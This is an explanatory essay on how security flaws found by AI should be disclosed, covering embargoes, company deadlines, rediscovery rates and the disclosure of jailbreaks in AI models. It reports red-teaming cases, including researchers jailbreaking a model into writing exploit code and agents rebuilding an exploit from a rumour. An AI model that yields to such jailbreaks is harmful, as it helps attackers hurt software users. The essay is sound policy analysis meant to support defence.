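Everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo until the public notice. CISA and its partners don't prescribe a length, but they warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw themselves, and that an embargo with many members is more likely to leak. Both problems arose with the PHP flaws of October 2026. At least four teams had found the flaws, and several companies had received the fix in advance.

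### No secrecy, no deadline, or a fixed one

Some developers would rather handle flaws in public from the start. *Security bugs*, part of the documentation for the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system, argues that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and has fewer ways to test it. Users also stay exposed while the group deliberates. Renaud Allard said in a mailing-list discussion that embargoes are a poor idea and always have been. But publishing a flaw immediately also tells attackers about it before anyone can install a fix.

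OpenAI prefers to report flaws privately, with no fixed deadline. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company's models are likely to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which may take makers longer to fix properly. Without a deadline, volunteers who maintain free software can work through reports at their own pace. But a maker who never fixes a flaw faces little pressure to do so, and its customers may never learn that they are at risk.

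A fixed deadline puts pressure on a product's maker to fix the flaw. The best-known deadline is in the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. The maker has 90 days to release a fix, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the release. If the fix comes on day 47, for example, the details come on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway, although it may allow 14 more days to a maker that is nearly finished. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90.

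Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which maker received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Its *Reporting Transparency* page still showed 90-day deadlines in early November 2026. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

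European law now requires manufacturers to report some flaws to the authorities, but not to the public. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, since 11 September 2026 a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy. The reports go to a national response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. In exceptional circumstances, the national team may delay passing a report to its counterparts.

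cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) warns that the reporting platform will hold a constantly updated collection of dangerous flaws, many of them unfixed, which makes it an attractive target. The duty applies only once attacks have begun, so it does not decide what should happen to a flaw that, as far as anyone knows, only a researcher's AI has found.

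### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models to search other people's software for flaws, but their rules for reporting those flaws are very different. The table compares Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027.

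| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others; 14 more on request if a fix is progressing | None |
| Flaws under attack | 7 days, with 7 more if the maintainer is working on a fix | May publish, with no set time |
| No reply from the maintainer | Turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish or inform bodies such as CISA |
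| Human checking | A security researcher has generally confirmed the finding | A security engineer reviews every machine-found report |
| Volume | Tries to agree a pace before sending a project many reports | No stated limit |
| Full technical detail | Generally 30 days after a fix | No separate rule |

Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines on 16 November 2026 in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*. Until the end of the year, its limit is 90 days for all flaws not under attack. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), Anthropic made the change because AI has made it more likely that two researchers will find the same flaw, and because it can also help developers write fixes. The 90-day limit was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay private for a long time and that a second discovery was unlikely.

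Because AI finds more flaws, OpenAI expects software makers to need more time to fix them, while Anthropic expects flaws to stay secret for less time. Both may be right, in which case no single deadline will suit a maintainer who has many complicated flaws to fix and little time before someone else finds them.

The backlog of unfixed flaws is already large. By 2 November 2026, according to its public dashboard, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them. Many of the reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have fixed the flaws. But outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, and many of these had not been reported to maintainers because there weren't enough people to write and send the reports.

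Anthropic reported 3,225 of the flaws directly to maintainers, without a check by an outside firm, and warns that some may be false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. If the direct reports were equally accurate, nearly 200 of them would be wrong, and maintainers would have to spend time ruling out each one.

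Anthropic has not always published on time either, as VulnCheck's count of overdue findings showed. IT之家 reports that maintainers with overdue high or critical flaws will get another 30 days, and that in January 2027 Anthropic will start publishing those still unfixed. Deadlines put less pressure on maintainers who have seen earlier ones pass without consequences.

### Are AI-found flaws already public?

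On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security fixes for the cloud software OpenStack, asked the public mailing list oss-security whether embargoes still made sense. Stanley's projects were receiving a seemingly endless stream of reports from people using large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, and to stop working on them in secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) quotes the message in full.

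Bachmeyer (2026) agreed, arguing that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question, so maintainers should treat the flaws it finds as publicly known. Other subscribers had seen signs of this in their own work. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat wrote that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws while those flaws were still under embargo. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that Samba received more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security flaws.

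The Linux kernel's developers went furthest, with Linux creator Linus Torvalds proposing a rule that any security flaw found with ordinary AI tools be treated as public. Willy Tarreau, another long-standing kernel developer, replied that this was only "99.9% true". Tarreau (2026) explained in *Documentation* that the kernel's security team had recently received up to three reports of the same flaw within two days, but that someone who had worked hard with a tool, or been lucky, might still have found a flaw that nobody else would.

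According to the kernel's documentation, people should now treat a flaw as public if AI helped them find it. They can report it on a public list, but they should not post the reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw. They should say only that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. So even the strongest opponents of secrecy in this debate want finders to withhold some details.

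Tarreau had changed how he handled flaws before the rule existed. In the oss-security discussion, he described removing unnecessary details from the public description of a fix and releasing the fix at once. He argued that every day of waiting leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the same problem.

### How likely is a second finder?

The case for an embargo depends on how soon someone else finds the flaw. If the chance of that is *p* every day, the chance that someone has found it within *t* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. The daily rates in this table are illustrative.

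| Chance per day | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.45% | 3% | 13% | 18% | 33% |
| 1% | 7% | 26% | 36% | 59.5% |

A 90-day embargo is a reasonable risk if the chance of someone else finding the flaw is 0.1% a day. At 1% a day, someone else is more likely than not to find it within the 90 days, and only an embargo of about a week keeps the risk low.

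Measurements from before the current AI tools suggest rediscovery rates below the lowest in the table. Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a private stock of flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 15–20% of flaws are found by someone else within a year. If those discoveries are spread evenly over the year, the figures correspond to about 1% and 4–5% within 90 days.

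Bagnall's estimate of "maybe a third" is much higher, but it is one developer's impression of one project, and he did not say over what period the duplicate reports arrived. If it was 90 days, the daily rate is about 0.45% (the middle row of the table), which is seven to ten times the rate implied by Herr and his co-authors' figures.

The benefit of a shorter embargo depends on the assumption of a constant rate. At a constant rate, shortening the embargo from 90 days to 30 would cut the risk of a second discovery from 33% to 13%. But if a third of flaws were easy to find, with a 10% chance a day, and nobody ever found the others again, the shorter embargo would have almost no effect. About a third of all flaws would still get a second finder within 90 days, as in the middle row, but 32 per 100 would get one within the first 30 days.

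Kernel flaws look more like the uneven case, since the kernel's documentation reports that several people often find the same flaw on the same day. If this is typical, 30 days is too long for an easy flaw, while a hard one might stay secret for 90 days or more. A finder would do better to base the embargo on how hard the flaw was to find.

The cost of the search gives some idea of that. Greg Dahlman, replying to Stanley, distinguished a flaw that a small model finds on a home computer from one that takes Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, for example, needed a thousand runs to produce its most serious finding once. Someone starting from nothing might have to spend a similar amount, though Tarreau thinks a determined researcher can make up for using a small model by running it several times.

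Two experiments support the idea that repetition matters. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found two of the flaws, another model found one, and the third found none. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models repeatedly on a larger set of real flaws that AI had found. Between them, the models rediscovered most of the flaws, though no single run came close to that total. Each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes than in one, and using several models helped further because they missed different flaws.

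Peter Gutmann told the list that in everyday use, Claude also gave at least partly different answers when asked the same question again. That weakens Bachmeyer's claim that everyone gets similar results, but others could still find the same flaw, because many people are running such searches and each can run them many times.

In both experiments, the models were told which files to examine, so the results probably overstate how easily someone searching a whole program would find a flaw. But the models were available by the middle of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

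Duplicate reports are an imperfect measure of danger. Most people who report a flaw mean no harm, and one company in the discussion argued that a second report may help a maintainer decide which flaw to fix first. Attackers who find the same flaw do not report it, so nobody can count them. The number of duplicates is best treated as a sign of how easy the flaw is for anyone to find.

### When a rumour is enough

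Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, discovered how little information other people need to find a flaw. Willison (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that developers of an OCaml project publicly shared a fix for discussion, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, strangers were probing a website for the flaw.

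Automated scanners constantly try common tricks on websites, so the timing alone does not prove that anyone had read the fix. Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy, who reports finding the exploit with AI agents "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did it. An attacker with the same hint could have used the flaw well before users had a fix.

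This was one flaw, and the person directing the agents knew the software very well. But the result fits the rediscovery experiments, in which models did well once someone had told them where to look. An attacker who hears a rumour gets some of that guidance and also learns that there is something to find, so a few failed runs are no longer a reason to give up.

Early notices therefore have to say very little. Project Zero's announcements name a maker and a product. iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* reports the team's view that the announcements should not help attackers, because the technical details stay private until the deadline. That is plausible for an entry such as "macOS Frameworks", which covers a huge amount of code, but would be less plausible for a small program of a few thousand lines.

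Anthropic reveals even less on its dashboard. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. Anthropic can then show that it knew of the flaw when it listed the hash. The dashboard also gives an earlier date for some entries, but that date comes from Anthropic's own records, so readers have to trust it.

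### The case for fixing together

Several people replied to Stanley that embargoes are still worth keeping. Dahlman argued mainly that AI speeds up finding flaws far more than fixing them. If a project drops its embargoes, it has just as many flaws to fix, but each one becomes an emergency that interrupts other work.

The number of reports makes this a serious concern. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. A maintainer who receives that many reports may be unable to fix all the flaws within a month, whether or not they are public.

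But secrecy also creates work. Stanley wrote that his projects' procedures were "bursting at the seams", and managing every report privately was part of the strain. When reports go to a private list, people who find a flaw also can't see whether someone has already reported it. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes kernel maintainers spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes that were already weeks old.

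Bagnall's figure for Samba is among the best evidence against secrecy, but Bagnall also saw a reason for coordination. AI makes it easier to turn a fix into an exploit, so it matters more that everyone gets the fix at once. Many products include the same free software, and each company has to prepare its own update. If one company releases early, as Chainguard did with the PHP fix, attackers can study its update while the other companies' customers wait for theirs.

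This argument justifies a much shorter embargo than the traditional 90 days. That period gives developers time to write a fix, but companies that already have one may need only days to coordinate its release. The kernel's rules, for example, allow its developers to hold back a finished fix for a flaw that is not yet public for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only so that others can test it and prepare a large release. Its developers release fixes for publicly known flaws immediately.

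Publicity can also discourage people from reporting flaws. ROI AI, a company that had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack, was disappointed when the project made a serious one public, and wrote that it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. It also said that nobody had told it that any of its reports were duplicates, and suspected that people were exaggerating the problem of duplicates. The company has an interest in how projects treat its reports, but OpenStack could lose useful information if other reporters feel the same way.

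Another option is to keep the flaw private and release the fix quietly, as Tarreau does. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that people who build on the software then miss important changes, because they can't examine every alteration to every project. The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that European law would require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027, so these people could follow the reports. That would not help anyone until then, because the reporting duty already in force covers only flaws under attack and severe incidents.

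CISA and its partners also tell software makers not to fix flaws silently. They quote CERT/CC's disclosure guide, which warns that users are far less likely to install a fix if the release notes don't mention the flaw. A silent fix works best for software that updates itself, and poorly where an administrator has to decide whether an update is worth installing.

Any of these arrangements would work better with more people to write and test fixes. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that around 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June to give important free-software projects a shared security response team and a single disclosure process. This support could matter more to a small project than whether its disclosure deadline is 30 or 90 days.

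### What a deadline achieves

A deadline protects users mainly if the maker meets it. Suppose a maker needs 60 days to write a fix and the finder publishes on day 30. Attackers everywhere can then work on the flaw for 30 days before users can install a fix. If the finder had kept quiet and the chance of someone else finding the flaw were 1% a day, there would have been only a 26% chance of a second discovery during those 30 days, and the second finder might have been harmless. But if the threat of publication gets the maker to finish by day 30, users get the fix a month earlier.

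Some evidence suggests that publicity makes companies fix flaws faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that a software maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given time once the flaw was public. This is the effect of publication itself rather than of a deadline, but makers presumably hurry to avoid publication for the same reasons that they hurry after it.

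Project Zero reported in 2022 that software makers had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it disclosed to them in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Its deadline was 90 days throughout, so the deadline alone cannot explain the improvement. Makers may have started taking it more seriously, or they may have become better at fixing flaws.

Neither result shows that makers could meet a 30-day deadline. Most of Project Zero's reports went to large companies with full-time security staff. A volunteer with 40 reports waiting cannot triple their pace to meet a deadline a third as long. Anthropic's policy makes some allowance for this with a 14-day extension and a promise to agree on a pace with maintainers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic will also negotiate longer timetables for flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards.

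### Does publishing details bring more attacks?

Studies of published flaws suggest that disclosing details leads to earlier attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that were made fully public immediately with flaws disclosed through a limited, coordinated process. Attacks on the fully public flaws began sooner and spread faster and to more targets, though the total volume of attacks was about the same. The effect was stronger when many flaws were being reported, perhaps because defenders were busy. If that still holds, now is a bad time to publish full details immediately, because AI is finding so many flaws.

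Releasing a fix can have a similar effect. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, studied attacks on decoy computers. When a software maker released a fix for a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

These studies are too old to include attackers with AI agents, and neither isolates the effect of a working proof of concept. That effect is hard to measure because researchers tend to write exploits for the flaws that attackers would want anyway. Most of the published exploits that VulnCheck counted led to no known attack, but some did not work, so the count is weak evidence of what a reliable exploit for an important flaw would do.

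The PaperCut campaign gives better evidence on that point, because the operator turned to a public exploit when the one written by AI agents proved unreliable. Published code was therefore still useful to an attacker with hundreds of agents. With PHP, too, the lack of an exploit that worked on busy servers may have kept the number of break-ins low. Publishing a dependable one in the first week would have removed that obstacle.

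### What to hold back, and for how long

Holding back details is only worthwhile if attackers cannot easily get them elsewhere. A public notice has to include which versions are affected, how serious the flaw is and what users can do until they update. Leaving this out would barely hinder attackers, who can have an AI agent compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, but it could lead administrators to put off an urgent update.

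A working exploit is different because it saves attackers the step that is still difficult. Some defenders also need one. The kernel's developers require a way to trigger a flaw before they accept a report, so that they can check whether their fix works. Companies that write rules for firewalls and other security software need to know what an attack looks like. Both groups can get the code privately, but it becomes more likely to leak as more people receive it.

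Ordinary administrators mostly need to know whether their own systems are still vulnerable. They can often tell from the version number, but some suppliers add a fix to an older version without changing its main number. In those cases, administrators could run a test that detects the flaw without taking control of the system. The test would also give attackers a clue about where to look, but they can get that from the fix once it is public. Finders can therefore publish such a test with the fix at little extra risk, and keep the exploit back for longer.

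Anthropic and Project Zero both wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full details. That is ample time for a web browser that updates itself overnight, but it can be too short for software on office computers, since *SoK* reports that a fix may take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Waiting six months for every flaw would leave defenders without information that skilled attackers had already worked out. Anthropic's policy lets the company extend the 30 days when a fix is unusually hard to install or affects unusually many systems, and shorten them when the details are already circulating or would help defenders stop attacks in progress.

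## How should a flaw in an AI model be disclosed?

Anthropic and Project Zero both start their 30-day wait when a fix comes out, but a flaw in an AI model may never be fully fixed. The developer can usually block a reported attack, but a variant may still work, as happened repeatedly with KataGo. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

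### Why software rules fit badly

Even a partial fix can make a model less useful. A stricter filter stops more jailbreaks but also refuses more harmless requests, so the developer has to decide how many of these refusals the flaw justifies.

The same weakness may exist in several companies' models. Software products often share a flaw because they contain the same code, and their makers can check whether they use it. With a jailbreak, someone has to try the attack on each model to find out whether it works.

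A company can change a model on its own servers for every user, but once it releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, people can keep using their old copies. The KataGo project, for instance, publishes networks from its entire training history, as Wang and colleagues note, so both attackers and defenders can get versions that predate the defence against the cyclic attack.

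Explaining a flaw in an AI model may give readers the exploit, because anyone who sees an example of a readable jailbreak can try it. A notice about a software flaw can tell people which version to install without telling them how the attack works, but chatbot users have nothing to install.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, divides flaws into two groups in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon do real harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. This group includes jailbreaks that work for many kinds of dangerous request, although they don't fit the third condition well. Most other problems, such as flattery or manipulation, count as behavioural flaws, and Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. Publishing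 that a chatbot manipulates people can help the public choose a safer one and is of little use to attackers.

### Go, where openness was cheap

Wang and colleagues disclosed almost everything. They published their code with instructions for running it, posted many game records on their website, and gave records to David Wu, KataGo's developer, for use in training. They also let anyone play the attacking program on the KGS server for a month.

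The researchers published their stronger attacks on KataGo without waiting for a fix. According to the OGS thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, the version of the paper with these attacks was out by 30 November 2022, about two weeks before KataGo's defensive training began.

The game records gave Wu examples to train on, and the code let other researchers repeat the experiment. The public bot let players check the results, which mattered because some had dismissed the first exploit as a technicality. Other bots on the server lost to it in ordinary play, and Wu and many others independently confirmed the weakness.

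The main drawback was that players learned the attack before most programs had any defence. Wu is the only developer the researchers list as having received their records, but people went on to beat several other programs. Kellin Pelrine had learned to attack KataGo from the same kind of records that helped Wu defend it, so the researchers could hardly have published them without also helping attackers.

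A former moderator of the Online Go Server took the opposite approach to an earlier trick, and was still withholding the technical details in 2022. In the same thread, the moderator described a player who cheated from several accounts by making a bot pass too early. The moderator tried to alert the bot's owner, heard nothing for several days, and shut down all the related bots once a second person started using the trick. The fix was fairly easy, and the bots were back within days.

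Keeping the cheat quiet limited how many people could copy it while the owner could not be reached, but it also left people who ran other bots with no reason to check them. Another poster claimed to have found the passing trick against Leela Zero more than a year before the paper, and Wang and colleagues then found that KataGo was vulnerable to a passing trick too. These may not all have been the same trick, but a public description of the first might have prompted developers to look for the others.

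Both approaches were easy to choose because the likely harm was only distorted ratings and a few days without some bots. KataGo's users suffered little from two weeks with a public attack and no defence, but a gap that long could be disastrous with a system that controls medical equipment or helps people plan attacks.

### Who gains from publication?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge cases with higher stakes, by asking how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

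How much publication helps attackers or defenders depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Publication helps defenders more when it brings in people to work on a solution, when an effective solution exists, and when that solution can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. In the notation of the first section, they can manage *L* + *C* but not *F*.

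Shevlane and Dafoe describe two ways in which publication can help a wider range of attackers. If only a few brilliant scientists could have discovered the knowledge, even very capable attackers need the publication. If the attack requires almost no skill, people with little ability can use it once it is published. A machine-found exploit that can be taught to others can meet both conditions.

As AI search makes exploits easier to find, more attackers can find them on their own, so secrecy stops fewer people. *Policy Pulse* reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a jailbreak that drew harmful content from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber query they tried. A capable criminal group could probably spend six hours too, so keeping such a prompt secret mainly holds back people with less skill. That is still useful, and Shevlane and Dafoe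 warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because there are many others.

They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned that way, everything would be published. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The table applies their factors to three cases. The judgements about jailbreaks are generalisations, and individual jailbreaks will differ.

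| Factor | Cyclic attack on KataGo | Jailbreak of a model on company servers | Jailbreak of released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found it anyway? | Probably not soon | Skilled ones often would | Skilled ones often would, with unlimited attempts |
| Can they use it once they see it? | Yes, with some skill at Go | Usually, by pasting text | Usually, by pasting text |
| Does an effective fix exist? | In part | In part | In part, for later versions |
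| Can the fix reach everyone? | Only people who update | Yes, at once | No, because old copies remain |
| How bad is misuse? | Distorted ratings | From rude replies to help with serious crimes | The same range |

Publishing a working example is hardest to justify in the last column, because it helps attackers for as long as the old copies exist. In the middle column, the developer can respond before much harm occurs if it hears about the flaw first.

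Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from software security. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Critics who wanted full publication borrowed from the same field, arguing that defenders need to know about an attack and that malicious people could build their own model anyway.

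Those arguments work well for software, where makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, but less well for locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy except to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. A teachable flaw in released weights is more like this case than like a bug in a web browser.

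Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were thinking mainly of AI used against society, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which is hard to counter because people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. Their pessimism applies less to models that run on company servers, because a flaw in a company's own model is often easier to deal with. They left out benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories.

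Their framework also covers what to publish. They suggest that code helps less capable attackers most, because capable ones can rebuild it from the paper. But a club player could get started with the cyclic attack from a few diagrams, and the code was of little use to them without thousands of processor-days. Keeping the code private is therefore not enough to make publishing a teachable exploit safe.

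Defensive material can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover and a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available, and the same reasoning applies to jailbreak filters.

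### Where can a finder send a report?

Someone who finds a flaw can tell the developer first only if there is somewhere to send the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

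Companies that make the underlying models did better. Only 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws. But someone may find a flaw in another company's product without knowing which model the product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling such products either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report the flaw.

Even companies that accept reports of AI flaws often exclude jailbreaks. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. By contrast, all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) accepted reports of that.

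Google gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing all of them may be infeasible. The second reason is strong, but the first leaves out people outside the conversation, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the model helped the user carry out.

A policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed AI flaws although its policy did not mention them. The survey also covers policies only up to about August 2025 and leaves out private programmes. The figures therefore measure how clearly companies invite reports and may understate how many they would accept.

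*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 flaw-reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

The proposed remedy is a single form that produces a standard report, which the finder can send to many developers and coordinating bodies at once. The form has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply. Following a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, it accepts reports of all kinds of flaws, not just security flaws. It does not store reports by default, since a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

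FLARE-AI exists as a demonstration, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. Its designers consulted 49 experts and watched researchers use early versions to report real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system in which a central body would route reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

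Both proposals include a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. This protection currently depends largely on each company. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of the others.

The law adds little certainty. *Policy Pulse* reports that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research does not bind courts, private litigants or the states, and that Britain has no statutory defence for such research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the disclosure project Disclose.io, covers ten US state bills on advanced AI, none of which has a safe harbour for research done with AI's help. The bills regulate developers, so they do not forbid the research, but one would require developers to plan for model-assisted cyberattacks. A developer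 may find it hard to tell an attacker from a researcher testing a system with permission.

### Paid to find it, paid to keep quiet

OpenAI's public *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, such as one that only makes the model swear. The company's terms, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, allow case-by-case rewards for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy.

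OpenAI pays for the most dangerous jailbreaks through private programmes. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants go through a selection process and sign a non-disclosure agreement. To win the earlier round, a participant had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions without triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). That round's non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

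The reward is modest compared with what the company offers for other flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that exceptional critical findings in the company's bug bounty can now earn more than three times as much. Piao and colleagues found that, across the industry in 2025, no company's highest reward for an AI flaw exceeded its highest reward for a traditional one.

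Keeping the winning prompts secret makes sense, because they could help someone make a biological weapon. But the clause also covers findings. Read literally, it would stop a participant from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness, or from telling the public that the safeguard had failed.

Longpre and colleagues worry about flaw reports that are never shared beyond the first developer to receive them. They were not writing about this clause, but their concern applies directly to it. Transluce acknowledges that confidentiality agreements may prevent it from following its disclosure policy, and promises to follow the policy's spirit where it can. A narrower agreement could protect the prompt while letting the finder privately warn other affected developers.

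### A report that took a model offline

In June 2026, a report about one jailbreak led to the worldwide suspension of a leading model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

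Anthropic then tested other models and found that all of them, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor. Its comparison with weaker models is still the right kind of test, because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says the researchers obtained information on how to conduct a cyberattack, while Anthropic calls the same material routine defensive work. The article argues that governments should intervene only through a stable and predictable process.

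Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily people can get it.

The last two scores depend on how well and how widely the exploit has been explained. A jailbreak that scores low when only one expert knows it could score much higher once someone posts a simple version. Developers would therefore have to rescore a jailbreak after any publication, and a finder could use the scale to estimate how publishing it would change the score.

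Anthropic also opened a channel on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These are company commitments, while the severity scale is still a proposal.

### What a finder can do

A finder has five main options, and can combine some of them.

| Option | Best when | How it fails | Status in late 2026 |
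|---|---|---|---|
| Tell one developer | Only its model has the flaw, and it can change every copy | The developer ignores the report, or other models have the flaw too | Established, but many channels exclude jailbreaks |
| Tell all affected developers | Several models have the flaw, and their developers can act | Someone leaks it, or the finder misses a developer | Transluce's policy allows it; a shared report is a proposal |
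| Publish the class of flaw without examples | People need a warning, and the description is not enough to attack with | Readers rebuild the attack, or do not believe the warning | Transluce's policy allows it; no common standard exists |
| Publish in stages | Developers can make real progress during the wait | The fix is late or does not last | Established for software; some evaluators use it for AI |
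| Withhold from the public | Misuse would be serious and easy, and no fix can reach most copies | Someone else finds it while defenders are unprepared | An exception in Transluce's policy; a contract term in OpenAI's biology bounty |

Telling one developer is the simplest option, but the finder needs a plan in case the developer doesn't answer. Most finders lack the power the Go moderator had to shut down the bots. Transluce reserves the right to give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers. This protects the finder and gives companies a reason to adopt better policies, but users may be harmed if the flaw becomes public before the developer can respond.

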